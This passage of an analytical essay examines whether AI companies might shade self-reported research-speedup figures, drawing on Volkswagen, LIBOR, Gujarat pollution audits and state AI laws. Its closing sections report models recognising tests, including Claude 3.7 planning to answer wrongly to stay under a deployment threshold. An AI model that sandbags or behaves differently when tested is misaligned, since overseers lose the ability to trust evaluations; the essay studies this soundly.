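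Still, the two are related. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa uses, a twelvefold uplift with unchanged compute makes progress 3.9 times as fast. The first two steps of Cotra's calculation give a speedup of between 2.2 and 2.6 times. All of these figures are above METR's central estimate, so either the staff overestimated their uplift or the formulas overstate its effect on progress.

Anthropic had already run into this problem in the spring, when staff using Mythos reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The company wrote that it took the figure seriously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a claim would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving up all AI help in exchange for staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Its author thought it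 very unlikely that the models were that useful.

People answering these surveys may also be thinking of something other than research output. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how much useful work people get done. Speed figures can be too high because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but were not worth doing before. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart a day and now makes ten, nine of which nobody needed. The researcher is ten times faster at making charts but has produced little more of value.

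Kwa raises the same possibility about Anthropic's code. AI might speed up the writing of some low-stakes code more than 20-fold, but that code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. At 5%, 20 times as much code is worth no more than the original amount of ordinary code.

METR's 2025 trial of open-source developers remains the best-known warning about such self-reports. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Yadav points out that the developers had worked on their projects for years and were already very efficient, so it was hard for AI to speed them up. They used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The slowdown METR measured is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's researchers in late 2026.

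The trial's more useful finding is that developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real uplift would be about 8 instead of 12, which still gives a progress speedup of 3.1 in Greenblatt's formula. The error would have to be much larger for the staff's answers to fit a twofold speedup under that formula. Nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as models improve.

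### From "may imminently meet" to met

In late September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure in a system card for one of its Haiku models later that autumn was about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's 1.9 came from adding newer internal models. These estimates may not all measure the same thing, but 1.5 is a surprisingly low floor for a company whose private estimate in August was just below 2.

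On November 2, Anthropic told investors in the registration document for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its reports three days later. Anthropic must have seen them in advance, because it had the right to redact them. On November 6, Cotra wrote that her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy suggested that the company had already crossed the threshold.

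On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So it accepted the threshold's consequences without saying that AI had already doubled its rate of progress. This is consistent with the August wording, and the policy allows it. Cotra, by contrast, thought the progress METR had already measured was enough.

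The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" took eight days. It could have come from a new forecast, METR's reports or reconsidering what "expect" means. Outsiders can't tell which without the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### Whether the August wording was shading

Nothing in METR's findings resembles Volkswagen's software. The closest case to tuning for a test involves an internal model that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the general skills that raise AECI scores, because it was meant for internal work. If so, a speedup calculated from the AECI would be too low. That would be an ordinary side effect of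 building a specialised model, and Anthropic disclosed both scores.

The August statement also differed from the Barclays submissions in which an employee gave one figure while privately believing another. Anthropic's private central estimate was also below 2, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. By the UK Supreme Court's test, "not yet by a factor of 2" was probably an opinion that Anthropic really held, but the company did not say how uncertain it was about that opinion.

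Anthropic reworded its threshold in July, and the timing resembles that of JPMorgan's change of risk model. But JPMorgan's new model halved its reported risk during a breach, while Anthropic changed a definition, published both versions and explained the change. The change was also not outcome switching, because Anthropic declared it. The new baseline could still have kept the company below its threshold in August, and comparing the August estimate with both the April and July baselines would settle whether it did. There is no sign that Anthropic held back a model around the reporting date to lower its figure, and the report included unreleased models.

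On the less charitable reading, Anthropic had an estimate that spanned the threshold of 2 but described it as falling on the convenient side, below 2. Confidentiality does not explain the wording, because "roughly two" would have given competitors no more technical information than "not yet by a factor of 2". The public also did not learn about the private estimate for nearly three months, which at twice the old pace is almost six months' worth of progress. From April until the November 2 filing, all of Anthropic's published descriptions put the company below the threshold. That would be suspicious if the true figure had been above 2 for much of the time, but it may not have been.

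The main evidence for candour is what Anthropic did next. It gave METR the private report and far more data than it had to. It let METR publish the private estimate and the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, although it could have redacted both. METR could have revealed that something was missing, so a redaction would have had a downside for Anthropic, but readers would not have known what the sentence was. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, thought that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed a lot of alarming information, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

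Anthropic also had little to gain from staying under the threshold in August. Crossing it would have required an outside review of a nearly unredacted report, but METR was already reviewing the private version that month. In September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down, which a company trying to hide its acceleration would be unlikely to do. METR's later index estimate of 1.9 also gives the August figure some support, although the two may use different baselines.

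The August sentence looks more like careless or cautious rounding than a deliberate attempt to avoid the threshold. But like shading, it left readers with a firmer answer than Anthropic had. Evidence of intent would have to come from the drafting record, such as an earlier version with "roughly two" and a message asking someone to change it, and no such evidence is public.

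## Who checks the figure, and what a false one costs

METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence than any other outsider, but only because Anthropic invited it, and another company could decline to invite anyone. Anthropic also decided how much of that evidence readers could see.

Verification means that someone other than the firm tests its figure. How well this works depends on who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker can see without the firm's help, and what happens to the firm after a false report. On-road tests caught Volkswagen because anyone could rent a car and measure its emissions. LIBOR submissions couldn't be checked against anything similar until banks had to base them on real transactions. Capital floors and trial registration work differently. Floors limit how much a firm can gain by choosing a convenient method, and registration reveals when a plan has changed. An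 experiment in India tested a package of reforms, one of which was that firms no longer chose their own checkers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

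*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements they reported. A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

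Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old arrangement. For the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
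- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The table compares the two systems for particulates, an air pollutant limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

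| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the state had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, the repeat readings would have bunched too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

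Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but this evidence is only a before-and-after comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and even an auditor who faces checks gains from being known as lenient if plants do the hiring.

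The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The board ordered a power cut or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to change even if their auditor was honest.

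Gujarat's board approved a reform based on the study in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed price, but software now assigns the auditors at random. Two years of data are not enough to tell whether the benefits last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

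### Income that someone else reports

Tax returns allow a cruder comparison, between income that an authority can check against someone else's records and income that it mostly cannot. People in the United States misreported 1% of wages but 55% of income from non-farm businesses they owned themselves, according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022). Employers tell the IRS what they paid each worker, but hardly anyone else reports what a self-employed plumber earned.

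These rates mostly describe individuals, so we cannot use them to predict how a large company behaves. *Tax Gap*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), attributes 56% of all unpaid tax to underreporting by individuals. Employers also withhold tax from wages, which leaves workers less to gain from a false return, and people who want to hide income may prefer to be self-employed. Even so, it seems unlikely that employees are naturally that much more honest than self-employed people such as plumbers.

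For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of an employer's report might come from the firms that rent it computing power. They could confirm how much it used, which matters for a speedup estimate, but they do not know how fast its research is going. Outsiders can also run benchmarks. The American think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) notes that in August 2026 independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own benchmarking showed some. Outsiders mostly test released models, so their results cannot establish how fast a company's unreleased models are improving.

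### The rules in late 2026

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The company chooses the capability thresholds in the framework and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A speedup threshold therefore becomes enforceable if the company puts it in this framework, but may not be enforceable if the company keeps it in a separate voluntary policy.

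The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Faster research is not on the list, so a speedup figure would appear in the summary only if the company had used it to assess one of these dangers. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

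SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is stricter than the test the UK Supreme Court applied to LIBOR, because under SB 53 an honest opinion must also be reasonable. If a company's analysts could defend any figure from 1.8 to 2.2, reporting 1.9 would probably be reasonable. The company's good faith would be harder to defend if a message showed that someone had picked 1.9 to avoid a duty.

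Such a message might reach the authorities through an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. An analyst who only compiles benchmark scores might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. Late amendments removed contractors from the new protections, according to a California Assembly analysis.

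New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has almost the same wording on thresholds, internal use and false statements, but a company needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than every three months. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended act has no whistleblower section but lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements. New York might be able to use that power to ask for speedup data without a new law.

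New York and California both considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement. New York's original act required an audit every year, and an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have done the same from 2030.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess serious risks during development as well as before release, report to the EU's AI Office, and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The code lists automated AI research among the capabilities to consider and forbids retaliation against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a company that gives it misleading information in response to a request.

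The White House has chosen an agreement with the AI companies, which the vice president presented in September as a way of working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies that met the task force in December were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. They also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

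| | Outside checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None |

If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the accord will start with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A well-known auditing firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution laboratory, which should help. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more where there are few auditors, but note that it was not enough to keep reporting reliable in some concentrated American markets.

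Neither the state laws nor the EU code contains a numerical speedup threshold, and press reports of the accord mention none. According to IFP, the state laws also require no disclosures specific to automated research. The closest proposal IFP describes is the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, which would require reports on internal models shown to be able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That wording doesn't include a number either, so a company would have to decide what counts as material.

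### Fines and the value of three months

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is trivial for a leading developer. Even the smallest company covered by the law's main duties takes in that much in about 18 hours.

Suppose such a company has annual revenue of $40 billion, and reporting a twofold speedup would delay its next model by three months. If the model would have raised revenue by 5%, the delay costs $500 million in sales, or perhaps $250 million after running costs. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. A company that made a false statement in four consecutive quarterly reports, each counted as one violation, would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. In the condition for shading, *F* would be so small that a false figure would be profitable even if detection were certain. The original maximum fines, $10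 million in California and up to $30 million in New York, would not have changed this.

The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion, and a 21% chance of paying that maximum would cancel the gain. But the EU would first have to ask for the information and then show that the answer was misleading.

*F* includes more than the fines. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and Anthropic has described its threshold in a securities filing. Staff may resign, and customers may leave. *G* may also be much smaller than in the example, since passing Anthropic's threshold does not normally require any delay. Stronger duties would raise *G*, so a legislature that attached a compulsory pause to a speedup figure but left the fines at $1 million would make shading more attractive than it is now.

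Authorities can also threaten to block a product rather than fine the company. Volkswagen ended its concealment when regulators threatened to refuse certificates for its new cars. New York's original act banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the amended version dropped that ban. It still forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

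### Evaluators, logs, ranges and subpoenas

One proposed remedy is to give outside evaluators standing access, so that a company cannot choose when to let them in. METR's investigation took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Four such reviews a year at each of the accord's six companies would take about 13 full-time people and cost $6.5 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. A levy on the companies could also pay for the reviews. New York's law already charges large developers to help fund their regulator.

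Finding enough qualified evaluators to assign at random would be harder. Evaluators also need weeks to learn a company's data, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor has a lot to learn about a client. A regulator could appoint an evaluator for three years and have a second team repeat the analysis for a random fifth of the quarterly reports, which would give a 59% chance of at least one repeat in a year. The second team could catch missing data and wrong calculations, although two honest teams could still disagree about the speedup.

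IFP proposes that CAISI place its own staff inside the companies, where they would see projects and internal models that a visiting team might miss. But Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors struggle to stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's affairs, so the staff would probably need to rotate.

Companies could also keep a log of indicators and send it to the government on fixed dates. IFP's suggested measures include how fast a company's models are improving and why, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, how it divides its computing power, and how often people review the work it delegates to AI. A company that had to record these every month could not choose the most convenient ones after seeing the results, and a sudden change of method would show up in the series. Companies could include the data in their quarterly summaries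 under state law, but this would help only if someone read them. Gujarat's board barely looked at the audits it received, and IFP thinks the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated research.

IFP would have companies publish these measures voluntarily, and would limit legal requirements to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. That avoids a heavy reporting burden, but it leaves a company free to stop publishing an indicator when the result becomes awkward.

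Reporting a range by a method fixed in advance needs no outside staff, so companies could start at once. The rule has to say which part of the range counts. Suppose a duty begins when there is at least a 25% chance that the true speedup is 2 or more. With a standard error of 0.3, a central estimate of 1.80 is enough to trigger it. If the company claims a standard error of 0.1, the threshold rises to 1.93, so a company at 1.9 could avoid the duty by overstating its precision. Under a rule that required near certainty, a company could avoid the duty by overstating its uncertainty instead. The company would therefore also have to commit in advance to a method for calculating the uncertainty, and an evaluator could later compare its ranges with revised estimates.

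A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, is the best tool for finding out why a company chose a figure, because drafts and messages can show what its analysts thought before anyone intervened. SB 53 helps a little by making companies keep, for five years, the unredacted text of the documents it requires. But investigations are slow. The FSA fined Barclays in 2012 over requests that traders had begun making in 2005, and an AI company could train many new models in seven years. Staff who expect a subpoena may also discuss awkward figures in person and leave no record.

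### The objection from trade secrecy

Companies can object, as Anthropic did when it explained its redactions, that the evidence needed to check a speedup would also help competitors. Each additional person who sees that evidence could leak it or become a target for spies. The objection is strongest against publishing the underlying data.

IFP replies that publishing most industry-wide technical measures would change little, because the leading American and Chinese companies already understand them. It argues that the public interest in company-level information about automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity, but accepts that details of new breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication and that some information should go only to the government. The claim that companies already understand the measures is plausible for general scaling trends, but much less so for what METR saw,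 since competitors do not yet know a company's latest research gains.

Confidential checking answers more of the objection. Drug regulators and bank supervisors routinely examine commercial secrets, and an AI evaluator could do the same under legal penalties for leaks. But confidentiality can also hide a regulator's poor decision. Carmakers negotiated privately with regulators over their emission controls, and the German authority approved Volkswagen's replacement software with its narrow temperature window. Readers would have some protection against this if the evaluator published what it examined, what it could not see and whether it agreed with the company. SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows, but no outsider has to confirm the justification.

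The final figure is much less sensitive than the data behind it. Trade secrecy may justify keeping the calculation from the public, but it is a weak reason to withhold the range.

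## Where the analogies with AI research hold and where they fail

Better checking costs money and exposes secrets, so it matters how likely AI companies are to misreport in the first place. The record of carmakers, banks and drug trials suggests an argument:

1. Crossing the threshold is costly for the company.
2. The company controls the measurement.
3. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a false or slanted figure.
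4. Firms in this position have often shaded their figures.
5. So we should expect AI companies to shade their speedup figures.

The argument only makes shading likely, so all four premises could be true of a company that reports honestly. Each doubt about a premise also makes the conclusion less likely. Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of the first three premises and thinks that half of all firms in this position shade their figures. If the doubts are independent, there is a 51% chance that the company is in this position, and the argument supports only a 26% chance that it shades its figures.

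### What crossing costs, and who is watching

Volkswagen had to pass an emissions test to sell diesels in the United States, whereas Anthropic wrote its own threshold, can rewrite it, and mostly owes plans and an outside review if it crosses it. The political consequences of crossing may be larger. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and consider how sensitive each would be. They note that a result showing AI systems outperforming human researchers could raise public fears about unemployment or a loss of control. But they also expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and companies with weak results to leave some out.

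Investors may also reward a high figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, at the core of its business plan. He writes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who believes that would rather see Anthropic report a research speedup of 2.5 than 1.5.

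In one dispute over an AI ranking, the figure was too flattering rather than too low. In April 2025 Meta entered a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a site that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, and it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that a few days later LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and announced changes to its rules.

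A speedup that pleases investors may alarm regulators, but company profits suggest that such opposed audiences don't necessarily keep a company honest. Firms like to show high profits to shareholders and low ones to tax authorities, and they can often do both legally because accounting rules and tax rules define profit differently. Suppose a company earns $100 million before counting the cost of a $50 million machine that will last ten years. Its accounts spread the cost over the ten years, so it tells shareholders that it made $95 million. If tax law lets it deduct the whole cost at once, it tells the tax authority that it made $50 million. Both figures are correct, so the company doesn't have to choose between showing shareholders a high profit and showing the tax authority a low one.

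Opposed audiences restrain a firm more when it must give both the same number or explain the difference. Large American companies have to file a reconciliation of the profit they report to investors with their taxable profit. But some firms will pay to keep a false figure consistent. In 2004 the accounting researchers Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew examined 27 American companies accused of inflating their earnings. They estimated that these companies had paid about $320 million in tax on roughly $3.4 billion of profits that did not exist. The tax came to nearly 10 cents per false dollar, which was not enough to stop them. It may have stopped other companies, but those would not appear in a sample of accused firms.

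An AI company can likewise report two correct figures, labour uplift and progress speedup. It can tell investors that its researchers are four times as productive, and tell regulators that progress has not doubled. It can even satisfy both audiences with one sentence, by saying that AI has made research much faster but has not yet doubled its pace. A rule could require any company that publishes one figure to publish the other, with the formula that connects them. Anthropic came closer to giving everyone the same figure when it announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, because investors and the public read the same words.

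### Whether the company knows its own speedup

An AI company controls the data on its research but may not know how much AI has sped that research up, whereas the Barclays submitter who was overruled in November 2007 had a number in mind, and Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. Well-informed outsiders have also disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula connects labour uplift with progress, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Kwa warns at the start of his note on Anthropic's productivity that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

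The available measures also tend to lag behind events. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, such as benchmark results, gains in computing efficiency and staff opinions. It adds that Anthropic has published several measures of automated research without proposing values at which they would trigger limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

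Staff surveys can overstate or understate the speedup from AI. Chan and colleagues point out that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. Researchers may also stop mentioning a task that AI has taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. Suppose AI made a researcher three times as productive last year as she would have been without it, and makes her four times as productive now. If she unknowingly compares herself with last year instead of with working without AI, she will report an uplift of about 1.3 instead of 4.

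This uncertainty gives us less reason to expect companies to shade their figures deliberately, since a company cannot hide a number it does not have. But it also leaves more room for wishful thinking. Analysts who would prefer a figure below 2 may sincerely find the evidence for 1.9 more convincing, and there would then be no message showing that anyone had interfered. A company could also avoid learning the figure by never running a trial that might give an unwelcome result.

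Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for information that would help with both problems. It asked what questions were in the company's productivity survey and how long people had spent answering them. It also wanted the company and key individuals, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, to state precisely how much they thought AI was speeding up labour. If a company had to record such estimates regularly, it could not later claim that it never had one.

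### A comparison with a world that did not happen

Investigators exposed most of the older cases by checking the firm's figure against other evidence, such as exhaust measured on the road or loans that later defaulted. The table shows roughly how long each practice ran before the first solid outside evidence of it appeared.

| Case | Threshold | Independent truth | Direction of bias | Years to detection | How discovered |
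|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | Legal NOx limit | Exhaust on the road | Down | About 8 | University road tests |
| LIBOR | None, but banks watched each other's rates | Real loans, where any existed | Down for reputation, either way for profit | Suspicion of lowballing within 1, traders' requests after 5 or more | Gaps with other rates, then internal messages |
| Bank risk weights | Minimum capital ratio | Later defaults | Down | About 6 | Economists' comparisons between banks |
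| Clinical trials | 5% significance level | Plan dated before the trial | Towards a benefit | Under 1 where COMPare looked | Comparison of article and plan |
| Carmakers' CO2 baseline | Required cut from the 2021 level | Measured value behind the declared one | Up | About 1 | European Commission's comparison of the two values |
| Gujarat factories | Legal pollution limits | Repeat readings | Down | About 13 | Field experiment |
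| AI research speedup | Twofold, set by the company | None for progress without AI | Down for regulators, up for investors | No shading established | Most likely an evaluator, an employee or a subpoena |

Detection was fastest where a rule had already required the firm to submit the figure needed for comparison, whether in a dated plan or as a measured emissions value. It took years where someone first had to think of collecting the evidence.

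Nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, but the company could estimate part of AI's effect by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, removing it from a tenth of them for a month would reduce that month's research output by 7.5%, which is a large loss, but the trial would still be possible. The teams without AI would still use code and ideas that AI had helped their colleagues produce, so the trial would miss some of AI's effect. The trial would also measure labour uplift rather than progress. Chan and colleagues add that such trials are hard to compare over time because the human participants differ.

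Outsiders cannot run this trial themselves, because they cannot get access to an AI company's research process the way anyone could rent a Volkswagen. People could discover the discrepancy in Meta's leaderboard entry within days because Meta had released a model to compare it with. Comparisons between companies do not help much either. Economists could compare German banks because several of them had lent to the same borrower, whereas the handful of leading AI companies each estimate the speed of a different research programme.

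Commercial secrecy makes claims about AI research speedup even harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take much of this finding on trust because Anthropic redacted the details.

The total rate of progress is easier to check than AI's share of it, but outsiders must wait until a company releases its models before they can test them and redraw the trend. They also need to know when each model became available to the company's own staff, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment. If a company reported 1.9 in August and released the relevant models by February, outsiders could check its trend about six months after the report. They could not check models that the company never released.

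### Scandals are a selected sample

Well-known cases such as Volkswagen's show that firms shade their figures and how they do it, but very little about how often, because the cases are well known only because the firms were caught. Suppose 1,000 firms report figures close to a threshold, 100 of them shade their figures, and investigators expose 20. A history of the best-known cases would then include only firms that shaded, although 90% of the firms were honest. The history would look the same if 900 firms had shaded their figures and investigators had exposed only 20.

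Studies that examine every firm in a group are better evidence of how often firms game their figures. Studies of Gujarat's auditors and German banks support the argument, but the registered results of the ten largest drug companies showed no clear sign of selective reporting.

Some banks have even overstated their risk, although doing so is costly. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks. Losses should exceed value-at-risk (VaR) on one day in 100, or about 74 times in the 7,354 trading days studied, but they did so only twice. The study estimates that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79%. If daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed the reported VaR this rarely only if it were about one and a half times the correct figure.

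A high VaR generally means a higher capital requirement, so these banks did the opposite of what the argument predicts. Pérignon and colleagues attribute this partly to extreme caution. The banks also seem to have added up the risks of different business lines without allowing enough for how often gains in one offset losses in another. They may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since a loss above the reported VaR is easier to notice than an overstated VaR. But the evidence covers only six banks in one country, so it doesn't establish how common such caution is.

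In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found a more mixed result in a larger sample of 15 large international banks from 2002 to 2012. The banks' losses exceeded their VaR 0.62 times a quarter on average, almost exactly what accurate models would produce over a quarter's roughly 62 trading days. But losses exceeded VaR more often in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, especially during financial crises. The average looked accurate because cautious and optimistic reports cancelled out, and the optimistic ones came from the banks that most needed to save capital.

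A firm can control a hard-to-check measurement without skewing it. The firms that skewed theirs usually had a strong and immediate reason. AI companies seem to have less of a reason at present, and this looks like the weakest part of the analogy. A compulsory pause, or the fear of losing a large contract, would give them a stronger one.

A reported figure just below the threshold is also weak evidence of shading. Suppose 30% of companies in this position shade, and those that do always report a figure just below 2. Honest companies with a true speedup close to 2 would report a figure below 2 about half the time. If a company reports 1.9, the chance that it is shading then rises from 30% to 46%. That is a good reason to send in an evaluator, but it would be unfair to treat the company as guilty.

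### Models that take part in the measurement

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but an AI system may come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Ferrara extends the idea of a defeat device to any AI system that meets three conditions: some feature of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system's behaviour changes with that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the system's result on the test's stated criterion. The definition does not require intent, and Ferrara argues that training alone has already produced such behaviour in leading models.

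The definition is broad enough to cover a model that does well on a benchmark because it saw the questions in training. Such a model is more like a pupil who has seen the exam paper than like Volkswagen's software. Models can recognise tests fairly well, although a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. Ferrara cites a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from ordinary use, meaning that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random example of ordinary use 83% of the time.

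*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case involving a threshold. Documents given to Claude 3.7 stated that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to answer some questions wrong to stay under 50%. It then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of whether it would do this, and submitted the correct answers.

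Such behaviour can arise without reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues recount an older experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and checked their rate of reproduction in particular episodes, to try to weed out those that multiplied quickly. The organisms that survived multiplied quickly except during the checks.

Kovařík and colleagues also calculate how much evidence passing tests provides that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding model is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code, and the company runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model misbehaves in a random 1% of tasks, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every test, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the model is safe. But if a misaligned model always recognises tests and behaves well in them, it will pass them all, just as a safe model would.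 The chance that the model is misaligned then stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

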